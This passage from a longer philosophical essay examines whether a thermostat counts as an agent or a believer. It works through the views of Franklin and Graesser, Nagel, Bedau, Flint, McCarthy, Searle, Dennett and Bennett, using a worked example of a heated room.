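The broad definition that Franklin and Graesser criticized requires only sensors and effectors. It comes from the leading AI textbook of the 1990s, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The definition doesn't mention goals or feedback, so a thermostat qualifies just by having a thermometer and a switch. Poole and Mackworth describe a thermostat as an agent that senses the world and turns a heater on or off in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their own textbook. They say its preferences, such as a pleasant temperature, are built in, although it "arguably does not know" that it has them. They add that an agent's preferences are often its designer's.

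These textbooks claim less than they seem to. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization", in a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote. Poole and Mackworth likewise say that whether an agent is purposive is a modeling assumption. One might model a drug-sniffing dog as having goals and another dog as part of the scenery. Neither textbook therefore shows that thermostats are agents. The authors chose a broad term so that one framework could cover everything from a thermostat to a team of robots.

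Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions of an agent from AI research and suspected that each grew out of the examples its author had in mind. Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the definition. Barbara Hayes-Roth required an agent to reason about what it perceives, which excludes a thermostat unless comparing two temperatures counts as reasoning. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings required it to communicate with other agents and take the initiative, which a thermostat doesn't do. José Brustoloni's definition, "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world", might include a thermostat while excluding all software.

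Franklin and Graesser's definition, which a thermostat meets, requires a system to pursue its own agenda. They allow that agenda to consist of goals that someone else designed in, so Powers's point about the setpoint does not disqualify the thermostat. They imagine an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells it, and argue that it acts on its own agenda when it consults George and obeys, although it sits on the fuzzy boundary of agency. A thermostat that follows its dial is in much the same position. Anyone who shares Powers's view will think that "own" means little here.

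### Taylor's objection

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the 1943 definitions were loose enough to cover almost anything. He observed that, under the definition of behavior, a still object "exhibits behavior" if other things move around it. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defined "correlation", and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some relation.

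The example of the still object does little to weaken their account, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had admitted that "behavior" was too broad to be useful until they subdivided it. The loose use of "correlation" is a more serious problem. A wind-up toy car runs on energy stored in its own spring, so its behavior counts as active. If it hits a wall and stops, it has reached a final condition with a definite spatial relation to another object, and we could interpret the wall as its goal. Only the requirement of negative feedback clearly excludes the toy, since its distance from the wall has no effect on how it moves. Taylor's objection is therefore a stronger argument against "purposeful" than against the narrower class that contains the thermostat.

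Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their paper in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. One of their arguments, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, concerns a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

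This is a good reply to someone who judges by behavior and still treats the two cars differently. It won't persuade someone who thinks that purpose depends on what produces the behavior. Taylor took that position in a rejoinder, where he tied purpose to desire and belief. The dispute then depends on whether a mechanism can have beliefs, which the car example can't settle.

### Goals that are missing or never reached

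A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses this case to argue that feedback alone can't define goal-directedness. The 1943 paper requires "signals from the goal", which a stream that no longer exists can't send.

The difficulty arises in a milder form with a thermostat. When it is −15 °C outside and the example room can get no warmer than 15 °C, someone who watched only the temperature might conclude that 15 °C was the goal. The natural reply is that under other conditions, such as with an 8 kW heater, the same thermostat would hold the room at 20 °C. The dial also shows the setpoint, whether or not the room ever reaches it. Rosenblueth and colleagues have a second formulation that fits this case better, in which the behavior depends on the difference between the present state and the final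 state.

Okasha grants that hypothetical behavior may help but thinks it is better to look directly at what is inside the system. He suggests that goal-directed systems may all have an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce their behavior. A system could compare this representation with its actual state and act to change its actual state. This would answer the salmon case, because a representation can outlast the thing it represents. But it would also replace the feedback view, since a thermostat would qualify only if its setpoint represents a temperature.

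A related worry is that behavior doesn't pick out a single goal. A thermostat might be aiming at a warm room, a warm sensor or a certain output of heat. Disturbances narrow down the possibilities. In cold weather, the heat output rises while the sensor reading stays about the same, which suggests that the goal isn't a certain output. A lamp next to the sensor can keep it warm while the room cools, so it shows which of those two temperatures the thermostat controls. An outside disturbance can't easily separate the sensor's temperature from the bend of the metal strip inside it, but this ambiguity is less troubling because the two nearly always change together.

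### The marble in the bowl

If someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl and lets go, it rolls back and eventually settles at the bottom. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that goal-directed systems are plastic, meaning they can reach their goal from different starting points, and persistent, meaning they compensate for disturbances. The marble is both, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

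Nagel wanted to exclude such cases, and Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tests a series of conditions that might exclude them. One condition requires the system to depend on at least two independent variables. A pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets it. If the condition instead requires two independent forces to restore the goal, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it, since both gravity and magnetism pull it back. Requiring more indirect causes doesn't help either, because one can always add machinery to a pendulum without giving it a goal.

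Nagel's best condition is that the system itself, not merely a law of nature, must make corrections balance disturbances. His example was the steam-engine governor. With the governor disconnected from the engine, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed. Bedau answers that a marble's return to the middle of a bowl also depends on the bowl's structure, because the marble doesn't return if the bowl is shattered.

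Bedau concludes that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl does nobody any good, not because the system is too simple. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would serve a goal. On this account, a thermostat serves a goal when it benefits a building's occupants. But if they move out and leave the heating on, the thermostat works exactly as before, and it is hard to see what goal it still serves.

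### Whether an error signal and an energy source make the difference

Engineers can reply to the marble example that a thermostat measures an error and uses it to control a separate supply of energy, while the marble returns using energy from the push that lifted it. The 1943 classification already excludes the marble on these grounds, classing its behavior as passive.

The example room shows that an energy supply isn't enough. Take the proportional controller with a gain of 2 kW per degree, and compare it with no controller at all but a wall shared with a water tank so large that it stays at 20 °C. If the wall conducts 2 kW per degree, the two rooms obey the same equation whenever they are between 17 and 20 °C:

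- dT/dt = 2(20 − T) − 0.2T, when it is 0 °C outside.

Both rooms therefore settle at the same 18.2 °C. Like the heater, the tank supplies energy that the disturbance did not provide. Yet the room beside the tank is like the marble in the bowl, because heat simply flows from the warmer place to the colder one.

Requiring a separate error signal distinguishes the thermostat from the tank better. A lamp beside the thermostat's sensor makes it cut the heat to the whole room, although the room is no warmer, while the tank has no sensor that a lamp could affect. Turning a dial by hand changes the thermostat's target from 20 to 18 °C, but changing the tank's target means cooling all the water in it. If someone cuts the thermostat's wire, the sensor and the heater both still work but no longer respond to each other. Nagel can use this last point to answer the shattered bowl example too, because the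 bowl has no connection that one could cut while leaving the parts intact.

An experimenter could find these differences with a lamp and a dial, without opening the device, but an ordinary record of temperatures wouldn't show them. The real difference between the thermostat and the marble is that the thermostat's small error signal directs a much larger flow of energy, which someone can redirect with little effort. This is a good reason to class thermostats with guided torpedoes and a weaker reason to class them with people, but it doesn't settle whether they are agents.

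### Optimizing systems without a controller

A more recent approach counts the marble as an optimizing system. Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. The definition applies to the whole system and doesn't require a controller, an error signal or a goal inside it. A ball in a valley meets the definition, but a satellite doesn't, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

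The example room qualifies too, if we include its thermostat, its heater and a supply of power. Nagel thought that a concept covering nearly every system that settles into equilibrium would be superfluous. Flint keeps it useful by comparing optimizing systems in three respects:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large. A barrier stops a ball in a valley, but a robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over.
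- **Duality** is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. The robot and the ball divide clearly, while a growing tree doesn't.
- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can do this to the robot, but no such change will send the ball to a different valley floor.

On the last two measures, the thermostat is closer to the robot than to the ball, because it is separate from the room and turning the dial changes its target. It is less robust than the robot, since it can't close a window or replace a broken sensor.

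Flint's definition doesn't determine which part of the system is the agent. A person trying to make money needs a working liver, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer of income. Flint argues that such questions have no answer in general, any more than we can say whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". The example room needs its thermostat, heater and walls to stay warm, so being necessary can't single out one of them as the agent.

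A view that separates the optimizer from what it optimizes would single out the thermostat, perhaps together with the heater, as the optimizer. But Flint treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems, one that includes the robot but not the tree, and gives no test for whether a thermostat belongs in it. He suggests that changes which alter a system's target without weakening its tendency to move towards that target may point to something like an agent. A thermostat's dial makes such changes easy, but Flint doesn't offer this suggestion as a definition.

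## McCarthy's view that thermostats have beliefs

Taylor tied purpose to desire and belief, so the dispute over the 1943 paper came to depend on whether a mechanism can have beliefs. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later argued that even a thermostat can. He asked when people are entitled to describe a machine in the terms they use for each other, and what they gain by doing so. He didn't claim to have found anything new inside the device.

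### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

To ascribe a belief to something is to describe it as having that belief. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, calls an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure or behavior, or how to repair or improve it. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

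McCarthy gives several reasons to talk about a computer program's beliefs even when we have all of its code. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment. Simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. A programmer can also trace a fault by first asking what the program wrongly believes, then looking for the code that produced the false belief.

Hardly any of this applies to the example room, where we can work out by hand what will happen over the next few hours. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats in order to study them. He chose the thermostat because a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves. He also wanted to provoke people who dismiss ascribing beliefs to machines as "mere intellectual sloppiness".

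### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's thermostat switches one degree below and one degree above its setting. With a setting of 20 °C, this is the thermostat in the example room. McCarthy ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs:

- below 19 °C, "The room is too cold"
- above 21 °C, "The room is too hot"
- otherwise, "The room is OK".

On McCarthy's view, if the example room starts at 10 °C, the thermostat believes for about three hours that the room is too cold. After that it almost always believes the room is OK, because the temperature only just reaches the two limits in its normal cycle.

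McCarthy ascribes no other beliefs to the thermostat. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the Battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language. We state a machine's beliefs in whatever language is convenient for us, as we do when we state a dog's beliefs in English, and we needn't assume that the machine stores any sentences.

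### Criteria for a whole scheme of beliefs

McCarthy uses what he calls a second-order structural definition to guard against ascribing beliefs to anything at all, which this freedom to choose our words might seem to allow.

For a particular machine, we could list in a table what it believes in each of its internal states. In McCarthy's notation, B(s, p) means that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. The list above is such a table for the thermostat. McCarthy thought it impossible to give a general rule for producing the right table for every machine, so he proposed criteria for judging a whole table once someone has suggested it. The definition is "second-order" because it applies to tables of beliefs and not directly to machines. A good table ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true.

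The thermostat's table does well on the main criteria:

- **Consistency:** The beliefs that a machine holds together should not conflict. The thermostat holds only one at a time.
- **Observation:** New beliefs should follow from old ones or arrive from outside, as observations or messages. The thermostat's beliefs come from its thermometer.
- **Rational action:** The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. When the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, it calls for heat.
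- **Economy:** The table should ascribe no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behavior and its changes of state.

McCarthy denies beliefs to stones on grounds of economy. A stone that doesn't change or do anything leaves nothing to explain, so an empty table of beliefs works as well as any other. An empty table for the thermostat would not explain its signals to the furnace.

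This criterion is weaker than it looks, because it compares tables of beliefs only with each other and not with ordinary physics, which accounts for the thermostat without any beliefs. It also doesn't clearly exclude the marble in the bowl. Since the marble moves, one could say that it believes it is to the left of the bottom and wants to be at the bottom. The observation criterion gives a better reason to reject this description, since the marble has no separate input through which information could reach it.

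The thermostat only loosely meets the criterion of rational action, which is that a machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. Strictly, this requires beliefs about what its actions will achieve. The thermostat has no beliefs about the furnace, so we have to supply the connection between calling for heat and getting a warmer room.

In a footnote, McCarthy adds that complexity is not the main test. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. The same may be true of a computer's hardware without its program. He doesn't explain why, but his criteria suggest that a car's own beliefs and goals would explain little, because most of what it does depends directly on the driver. Cruise control would be an exception, because we could say that it believes the car is going too slowly.

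McCarthy compares finding a good table of beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We can't prove that our solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behavior is like a very short message, so more than one table can fit it. McCarthy himself suggests a second table, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he isn't sure which table is better. Another table, less favorable to his view, would account for exactly the same signals by saying that the thermostat believes its metal strip is bent too far and wants it straight.

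The rival table about the metal strip is a serious problem because, on McCarthy's account, a machine has a belief only if every reasonably good table ascribes it. If the rival is good enough, the thermostat has no belief about the room. But McCarthy also prefers tables that apply to a whole family of machines, and the three beliefs about the room fit all thermostats, including the many that measure temperature without a metal strip. He considers this the main advantage of ascribing these beliefs, which has only "modest intellectual benefit" for a single thermostat.

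The criteria also apply to more complex controllers. McCarthy would like to treat changes in a machine's internal state as changes of belief where reasonable. If a cold spell raises the running total in integral action from 4 to 5 degree-hours, that would be a reason to ascribe a further belief to the controller, perhaps that the room now needs 5 kW. It is harder to say whether the total really has that content, and some researchers have tried to answer this by defining beliefs mathematically.

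### The stuck valve and the cut wires

McCarthy's best evidence that it is useful to talk about thermostats having beliefs comes from his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and another thermostat told the furnace when to heat the water. One day it was too hot upstairs. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were too cold, and another was that the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. It turned out that neither thermostat was mistaken, and that the system had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

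Each of these descriptions points a plumber to a different part. A false belief about the rooms suggests a fault in the upstairs sensor, and a false belief about the water suggests a fault in the furnace's sensor. If the system tried and failed, the fault lies somewhere after the command.

An engineer could sort the same faults without mentioning beliefs, by asking whether a sensor or a valve had failed. The story therefore shows that belief language is convenient, but not that it is indispensable. Convenience was enough for McCarthy. In a draft of a popular article, McCarthy (1983) approves of ascribing human qualities to machines when it lets us say something we couldn't say as conveniently in another way, though he considers it silly to hit a computer terminal because "it hates me".

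The same language also helps to describe what the heating system lacked. It didn't know that it couldn't shut off the water, so it neither reported the failure nor worked around it. The household worked around it by turning off all the heating until the house cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy remarks that the system was physically capable of doing this but had neither the knowledge nor the will. A more advanced system would know whether its attempted actions had succeeded.

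McCarthy also asks whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He would like to say yes, because this would help someone repair it. But the thermostat's signals no longer have any effect, so its actions give little reason to ascribe this knowledge to it on grounds of rationality. McCarthy justifies the ascription by saying that we may regard the object as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts. This justification relies on the thermostat's purpose, which depends on the people who made it and use it.

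### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's view was absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argues against the claim that a computer literally has a mind if it runs the right program, and he also attacks McCarthy's remark about thermostats. If McCarthy is right, Searle writes, the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the same sense as people do.

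Searle objects that McCarthy's view would leave the science of mind without a subject. In his view, that science has to explain what distinguishes minds from everything else. The difference must lie in the systems themselves, or an observer would be free to count hurricanes as mental and people as not. If thermostats have beliefs, "the mind is everywhere", and no difference remains to be explained. Searle holds that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He admits that he asserts this without argument, since refuting McCarthy is not the aim of his article.

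Searle describes what a real belief would involve. It would have content and conditions under which it was true. It would also have a direction of fit, meaning that it is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is for the world to match the desire. It could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational.

The thermostat comes closer to having some of these features than Searle allows. If a lamp makes the thermostat in the example room read 3 degrees too warm, the thermostat will falsely believe that the room is OK at 17 °C. The setpoint has the opposite direction of fit from a belief, because the thermostat changes the room to match it. But nothing in the thermostat corresponds to a nervous or dogmatic belief.

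Searle would probably answer that the reading at 17 °C is a mistake only because of what we want from the thermostat. He accepts that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but he takes this as a metaphor. In his view, we naturally talk as if our tools had purposes and perceptions because they are extensions of our own purposes. The case of the cut wires supports him, because there McCarthy has to appeal to what the device is for.

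In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle later recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the same three beliefs as in his paper, but with "just right" instead of "OK".

### Separate qualities instead of a mind

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replies that Searle misunderstood him. McCarthy had written that "most machines" seem to have beliefs, and Searle extended this to telephones, adding machines and light switches. But McCarthy had written it only of machines that can solve problems. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only where this is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. That person might be a child, who will easily understand that holding a candle under the thermostat can fool it into turning off the furnace.

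McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we dealt only with empty sets and single objects, but a good number system includes 0 and 1. This comparison is a fair reason to include simple cases in a theory of belief, provided that the same laws cover simple and complex cases, as they do in arithmetic. McCarthy's criteria are a first attempt at such laws, and he admits they are somewhat vague.

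McCarthy's best answer to the worry about the science of mind is already in the 1979 paper, where he ascribes mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them into a concept of mind. In another draft of the popular article, McCarthy (1983) explains why he rejects a yes-or-no attitude to whether machines have minds. If we defined a mind by most of the qualities people have, we would conclude that present machines have no minds, and we would lose the help of everyday psychology in understanding them.

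McCarthy's argument doesn't require a thermostat to have a mind, although he once refers to machines' "varied little minds". People would still differ from thermostats in many ways, such as by reasoning from one belief to another, having beliefs about beliefs, and having a concept of themselves. A science of the mind could study these abilities even if simple beliefs turned out to be common.

This reply doesn't show that thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as people, and McCarthy's own condition for a legitimate ascription makes that hard to show. If we learn that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to close a window, put on a sweater, or complain. If we learn the same about a thermostat, we expect it to turn on the heat and do little else. The two ascriptions convey some of the same information, but McCarthy doesn't say how much they must have in common. He could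 say that the rest of what we expect from the woman depends on her other beliefs and abilities, which he would ascribe separately. That works only if a belief can remain the same belief without those other beliefs, and someone on Searle's side would doubt that it can.

McCarthy and Searle also differ about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle's later accounts closely connect understanding with consciousness, and that someone who rejects this connection could accept one without the other. McCarthy explains awareness as belief in certain sentences, so on his account a belief doesn't require conscious experience.

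### From beliefs to agency

Even if a thermostat has three beliefs and a goal, it may not be an agent. McCarthy doesn't define "agent" in his paper, but he discusses some qualities that a stricter definition might require.

McCarthy suggests calling a machine's action deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Applying this test requires a description in which we can change the intention and leave everything else the same, and a thermostat is simple enough to have one. A thermostat that turns on the heater at 18 °C would not have done so if its setpoint had been 15 °C. If a setpoint counts as an intention, turning on the heater is therefore a deliberate action.

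A thermostat's setpoint probably should not count as an intention. McCarthy suggests that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. A thermostat has no beliefs about its own actions, so it can't have intentions in this sense. It can't act freely in McCarthy's sense either, because a free action comes from a belief such as "I should turn on the heat now" and would not have happened if the machine had believed the opposite.

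Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat doesn't make it responsible for anything. McCarthy thought that we could judge a machine's actions morally only if we could ascribe to it beliefs about the welfare of others, such as the belief that an action would harm someone. No machine of his time had such beliefs.

A thermostat with intentions of this kind would need beliefs about what it can do and what would happen as a result. Model predictive control comes closer, because it compares sequences of heater settings by their predicted results. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, McCarthy (1983) planned to make an imaginary thermostat more and more elaborate until it became hard to describe without mental terms. The planner in the example room may already be near that point. When it starts the heater at 4:04 instead of 5:19, the easiest explanation for the occupants is that it expects a colder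 night and wants the room warm by seven. An engineer could explain the cost function and the forecast instead, but that would take much longer.

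## Dennett's view that agency depends on what the intentional stance predicts

The occupants who say that the planner expects a cold night can predict that the heating will start early, and so can the engineer who knows its cost function. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that if people, like the occupants, can reliably predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. Dennett judges a table of beliefs by how well it predicts, whereas McCarthy used criteria such as consistency and economy. Dennett writes more about belief than about agency, but his method starts by treating the system as an agent, so other researchers have also used it as an account of agency.

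### Three ways to predict the same thermostat

Dennett calls each method of prediction a stance. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the example room is at 20 °C and cooling, with the heater off.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a device's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that shrink by different amounts as they cool, which makes the strip bend. We could calculate from the properties of the metals that the strip will touch an electrical contact at 19 °C, and from the equation for the room's heat loss that this will happen in about 15 minutes. Current will then flow to the heater.

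In the design stance, we ignore the strip and assume that the thermostat works as its designers intended. The dial is at 20 °C and the manual gives a switching band of one degree either side, so we predict that the heater will come on at 19 °C. This is quicker than using the physical stance, and it works just as well for an electronic thermostat with no strip. But it predicts only what the device does when it works properly. If the contacts have welded together, the heater can't switch off at 21 °C, and we have to go back to the physical stance to predict that the room will approach 30 °C.

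When we take the intentional stance toward a thermostat, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what it believes will satisfy its wants. If we take it to want the room at about 20 °C and expect it soon to believe that the room is too cold, we predict that it will turn on the heater. Dennett's rule is to ascribe belief in all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lamp that warms the sensor.

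For the on-off thermostat, the intentional stance adds nothing to the design stance and is less exact, because we can't work out from "too cold" that the heater will come on at 19 °C. The intentional stance is more useful for the planner, because occupants who don't know about the cost function can still predict that it will start early on a cold night.

### What it takes to be a believer

The intentional stance works at least a little on a surprising range of things. Dennett's examples include clams, chess computers and lightning, which an electrician told him wants to find the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett declines to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it convenient to treat as if they did, because he thinks the sorting would either never end or end arbitrarily.

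Dennett's view invites the objection that everything is a believer. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and made up its beliefs to fit, so the intentional stance added no predictive power.

The intentional stance is more useful for predicting a thermostat than a lectern. If someone turns the dial down to 18 °C, a person who knows only what thermostats are for can predict that the heater will stay off for longer. Dennett defines an intentional system as one that we can predict reliably and "voluminously" from the intentional stance, and he calls the thermostat a "degenerate" case. Orseau and colleagues report that he later called it the simplest artifact that can sustain the stance. However, it is hard to see how the thermostat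 meets the "voluminously" condition, since there is so little about it to predict.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a stricter test that interpretationists like Dennett use to avoid ascribing beliefs to thermometers. A system passes only if ascribing beliefs to it explains its behavior better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does. An on-off thermostat fails because the design stance, which treats it as an artifact, explains its behavior at least as well.

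### The enriched thermostat

Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he points out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can ascribe to it only the belief that something is too much one way or the other, and that a certain action will correct this. The same mechanism could control something other than temperature. The thermostat in the example room could keep the water in a tank between 19 and 21 cm deep if a float replaced its thermometer and a pump replaced its heater.

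Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognize huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also imagines it choosing the boiler's fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checking the weather stripping.

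Each addition connects the thermostat's internal states to more inputs and outputs. A thermometer reading, a shivering occupant or a remark can now cause the state we call a belief that the room is cold, and that state can lead the device to order fuel as well as signal the boiler. We could no longer expect the device to work if we connected it to a water tank, because nothing about the tank would correspond to the shivering people or the fuel dealer. With enough additions, its internal states make sense in practice for only one kind of environment. Dennett says the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room, partly because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work.

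The environment also constrains the system's internal state. If we move the simple thermostat to a water tank, it works as before, but the enriched one would detect the change and go into a different state. Dennett thinks this close fit between a system and its surroundings is what people mean when they say the system represents its surroundings. On his view, we can ascribe beliefs to a system before we find representations inside it. We first find that the intentional stance works, and then interpret some of the internal states as representations because of their role in controlling behavior.

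Planning alone doesn't make a controller much harder to move to a different system. Suppose a water tank leaks through a pipe into a reservoir at a rate proportional to the difference between their levels. The tank's level could then follow the same equation as the temperature of the example room. MPC could run a pump that fills the tank with the same program it now uses for the heater, given a forecast of the reservoir's level instead of the outdoor temperature. On Dennett's account, a planner with one sensor, one forecast and one heater is therefore not much closer to having beliefs about heat than the on-off thermostat is. More kinds of sensors and actions would make a bigger difference.

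### No sharp point at which belief begins

Dennett says there is "no magic moment" at which a series of increasingly elaborate thermostats first includes one that really represents the world. Each addition only reduces the number of environments in which the device would work, and that number never quite falls to one, even for people. Dennett borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that what its people call water has a different chemical makeup. If someone moved you there in an instant, you wouldn't notice, much as the simple thermostat wouldn't detect that it was controlling a tank.

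For both thermostats and people, what a belief is about depends on actual connections. The thermostat's belief is about the boiler it controls, and yours is about the boiler in your cellar rather than its twin on the other planet. Dennett concludes that thermostats and people differ only in degree, but so greatly that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works inside.

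This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that the simplest thermostat has beliefs. A gradual series can start with something that has none, just as a man of 150 cm is clearly not tall even though no single millimeter makes a man tall.

### The Martian who predicts by physics alone

If belief depends on successful prediction, it may seem to depend on who is predicting. An engineer has no need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, while someone with no mechanical knowledge may find it useful. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this worry to people. He imagined Martians so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They could predict the day's closing stock prices by calculating the motion of every particle on Wall Street. It seems to follow that people aren't believers from the Martians' point of view.

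Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians would not see what these movements have in common unless they also saw them as ways of ordering shares.

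Dennett then imagines a prediction contest. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy wine. A human who hears only her side of the call predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the car braking at an intersection to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to him. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

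Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, makes a similar point about predicting how an animal will respond to a predator. A physiologist whose knowledge of the animal's brain is slightly imperfect can predict that it will go to a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to escape. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, though perhaps not what.

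Thermostats produce a real pattern too. A person who knows only the thermostat's settings can predict that the example room will be between 19 and 21 °C at midnight, as long as the outdoor temperature stays above −11 °C. A physicist who calculated the temperature from the room's present state would need to know the night's weather. But we can see this pattern from the design stance, without ascribing beliefs to the thermostat. Dennett's reply therefore shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the observer, but it doesn't show that the pattern is one of belief.

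### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who largely agreed with Dennett, thought this was where Dennett went wrong about thermostats. Physical explanations go deeper and can be more precise than explanations by belief and desire, so we need a reason to explain anything by belief and desire. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) accepts only one reason, that such explanations can unite behavior that has no single physical explanation. An animal may look for food by running, digging or climbing, in response to various sights, sounds and smells. We can explain all of these episodes by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it.

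In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett holds that an account of behavior in terms of beliefs and desires is false if one mechanism covers all the same cases. A simple thermostat therefore fails what he calls the unity condition. We can describe it as keeping a room close to 68 °F, but we can instead say that its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F, which covers all the same cases without mentioning a goal. We might likewise think that a chameleon aims its tongue at a fly because it wants to eat it. If we then learned that a simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we would conclude that the mechanism was all there was to it.

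The condition depends on how many mechanisms there actually are, so a thermostat doesn't gain beliefs just because we don't know how it works. Bennett also counts rules that differ only in the values of a few parameters as a single mechanism, so a dial that can select any temperature doesn't give the thermostat more than one. He does grant that thermostats, unlike vending machines, have the bare skeleton of belief and desire. We can at least say that a thermostat closes its switch because it "thinks" this will warm the room.

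### A thermostat with three ways to warm the room

Suppose that we give the thermostat in the example room a motor to close the window, another to raise the blind, and sensors for the window and for sunlight. When the temperature falls below 19 °C, it follows three rules:

- If the window is open, close it.
- If the window is closed, the sun is shining on it and the blind is down, raise the blind.
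- Otherwise, turn on the heater.

These actions involve different sensors and motors, and their common feature is that they warm the room. (Three electric heaters on the same switch would count as one mechanism.) It is therefore more reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to this thermostat than to the original, but probably still not very reasonable. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, writes that a mechanistic explanation is better than a single explanation by goals if it needs only one generalization, "or even, perhaps, two or three". For a case somewhat further up the scale, he would say that talk of beliefs is permissible but not very good.

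Bennett adds that the mechanisms must not occur together by coincidence. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They happen to be all the cities Joe knows that are governed through wards, but this gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. The three-way thermostat passes this test because a designer chose each rule for its effect on the temperature. A visitor who had seen the thermostat close the window and run the heater would have some reason to expect it to use the sun as well.

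To find out whether a goal explains more than a set of rules does, Bennett recommends changing the conditions until the two explanations predict different behavior. We could break the heater on a cloudy day when the window is closed. If the thermostat did whatever it thought would warm the room, it would soon try something else. Instead, it keeps sending power to the broken heater, as the third rule predicts. Dennett's enriched thermostat might call a repairman, so Dennett and Bennett could agree that it has beliefs while still disagreeing about the original thermostat.

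The unity condition tests for versatility rather than foresight, as the case of MPC shows. Explicit MPC shows that the planner's whole policy can be stored in a table. In the example room, the table's entries would differ only in a few parameters, so the planner probably has one mechanism by Bennett's way of counting. The three-way thermostat has three, although it plans nothing.

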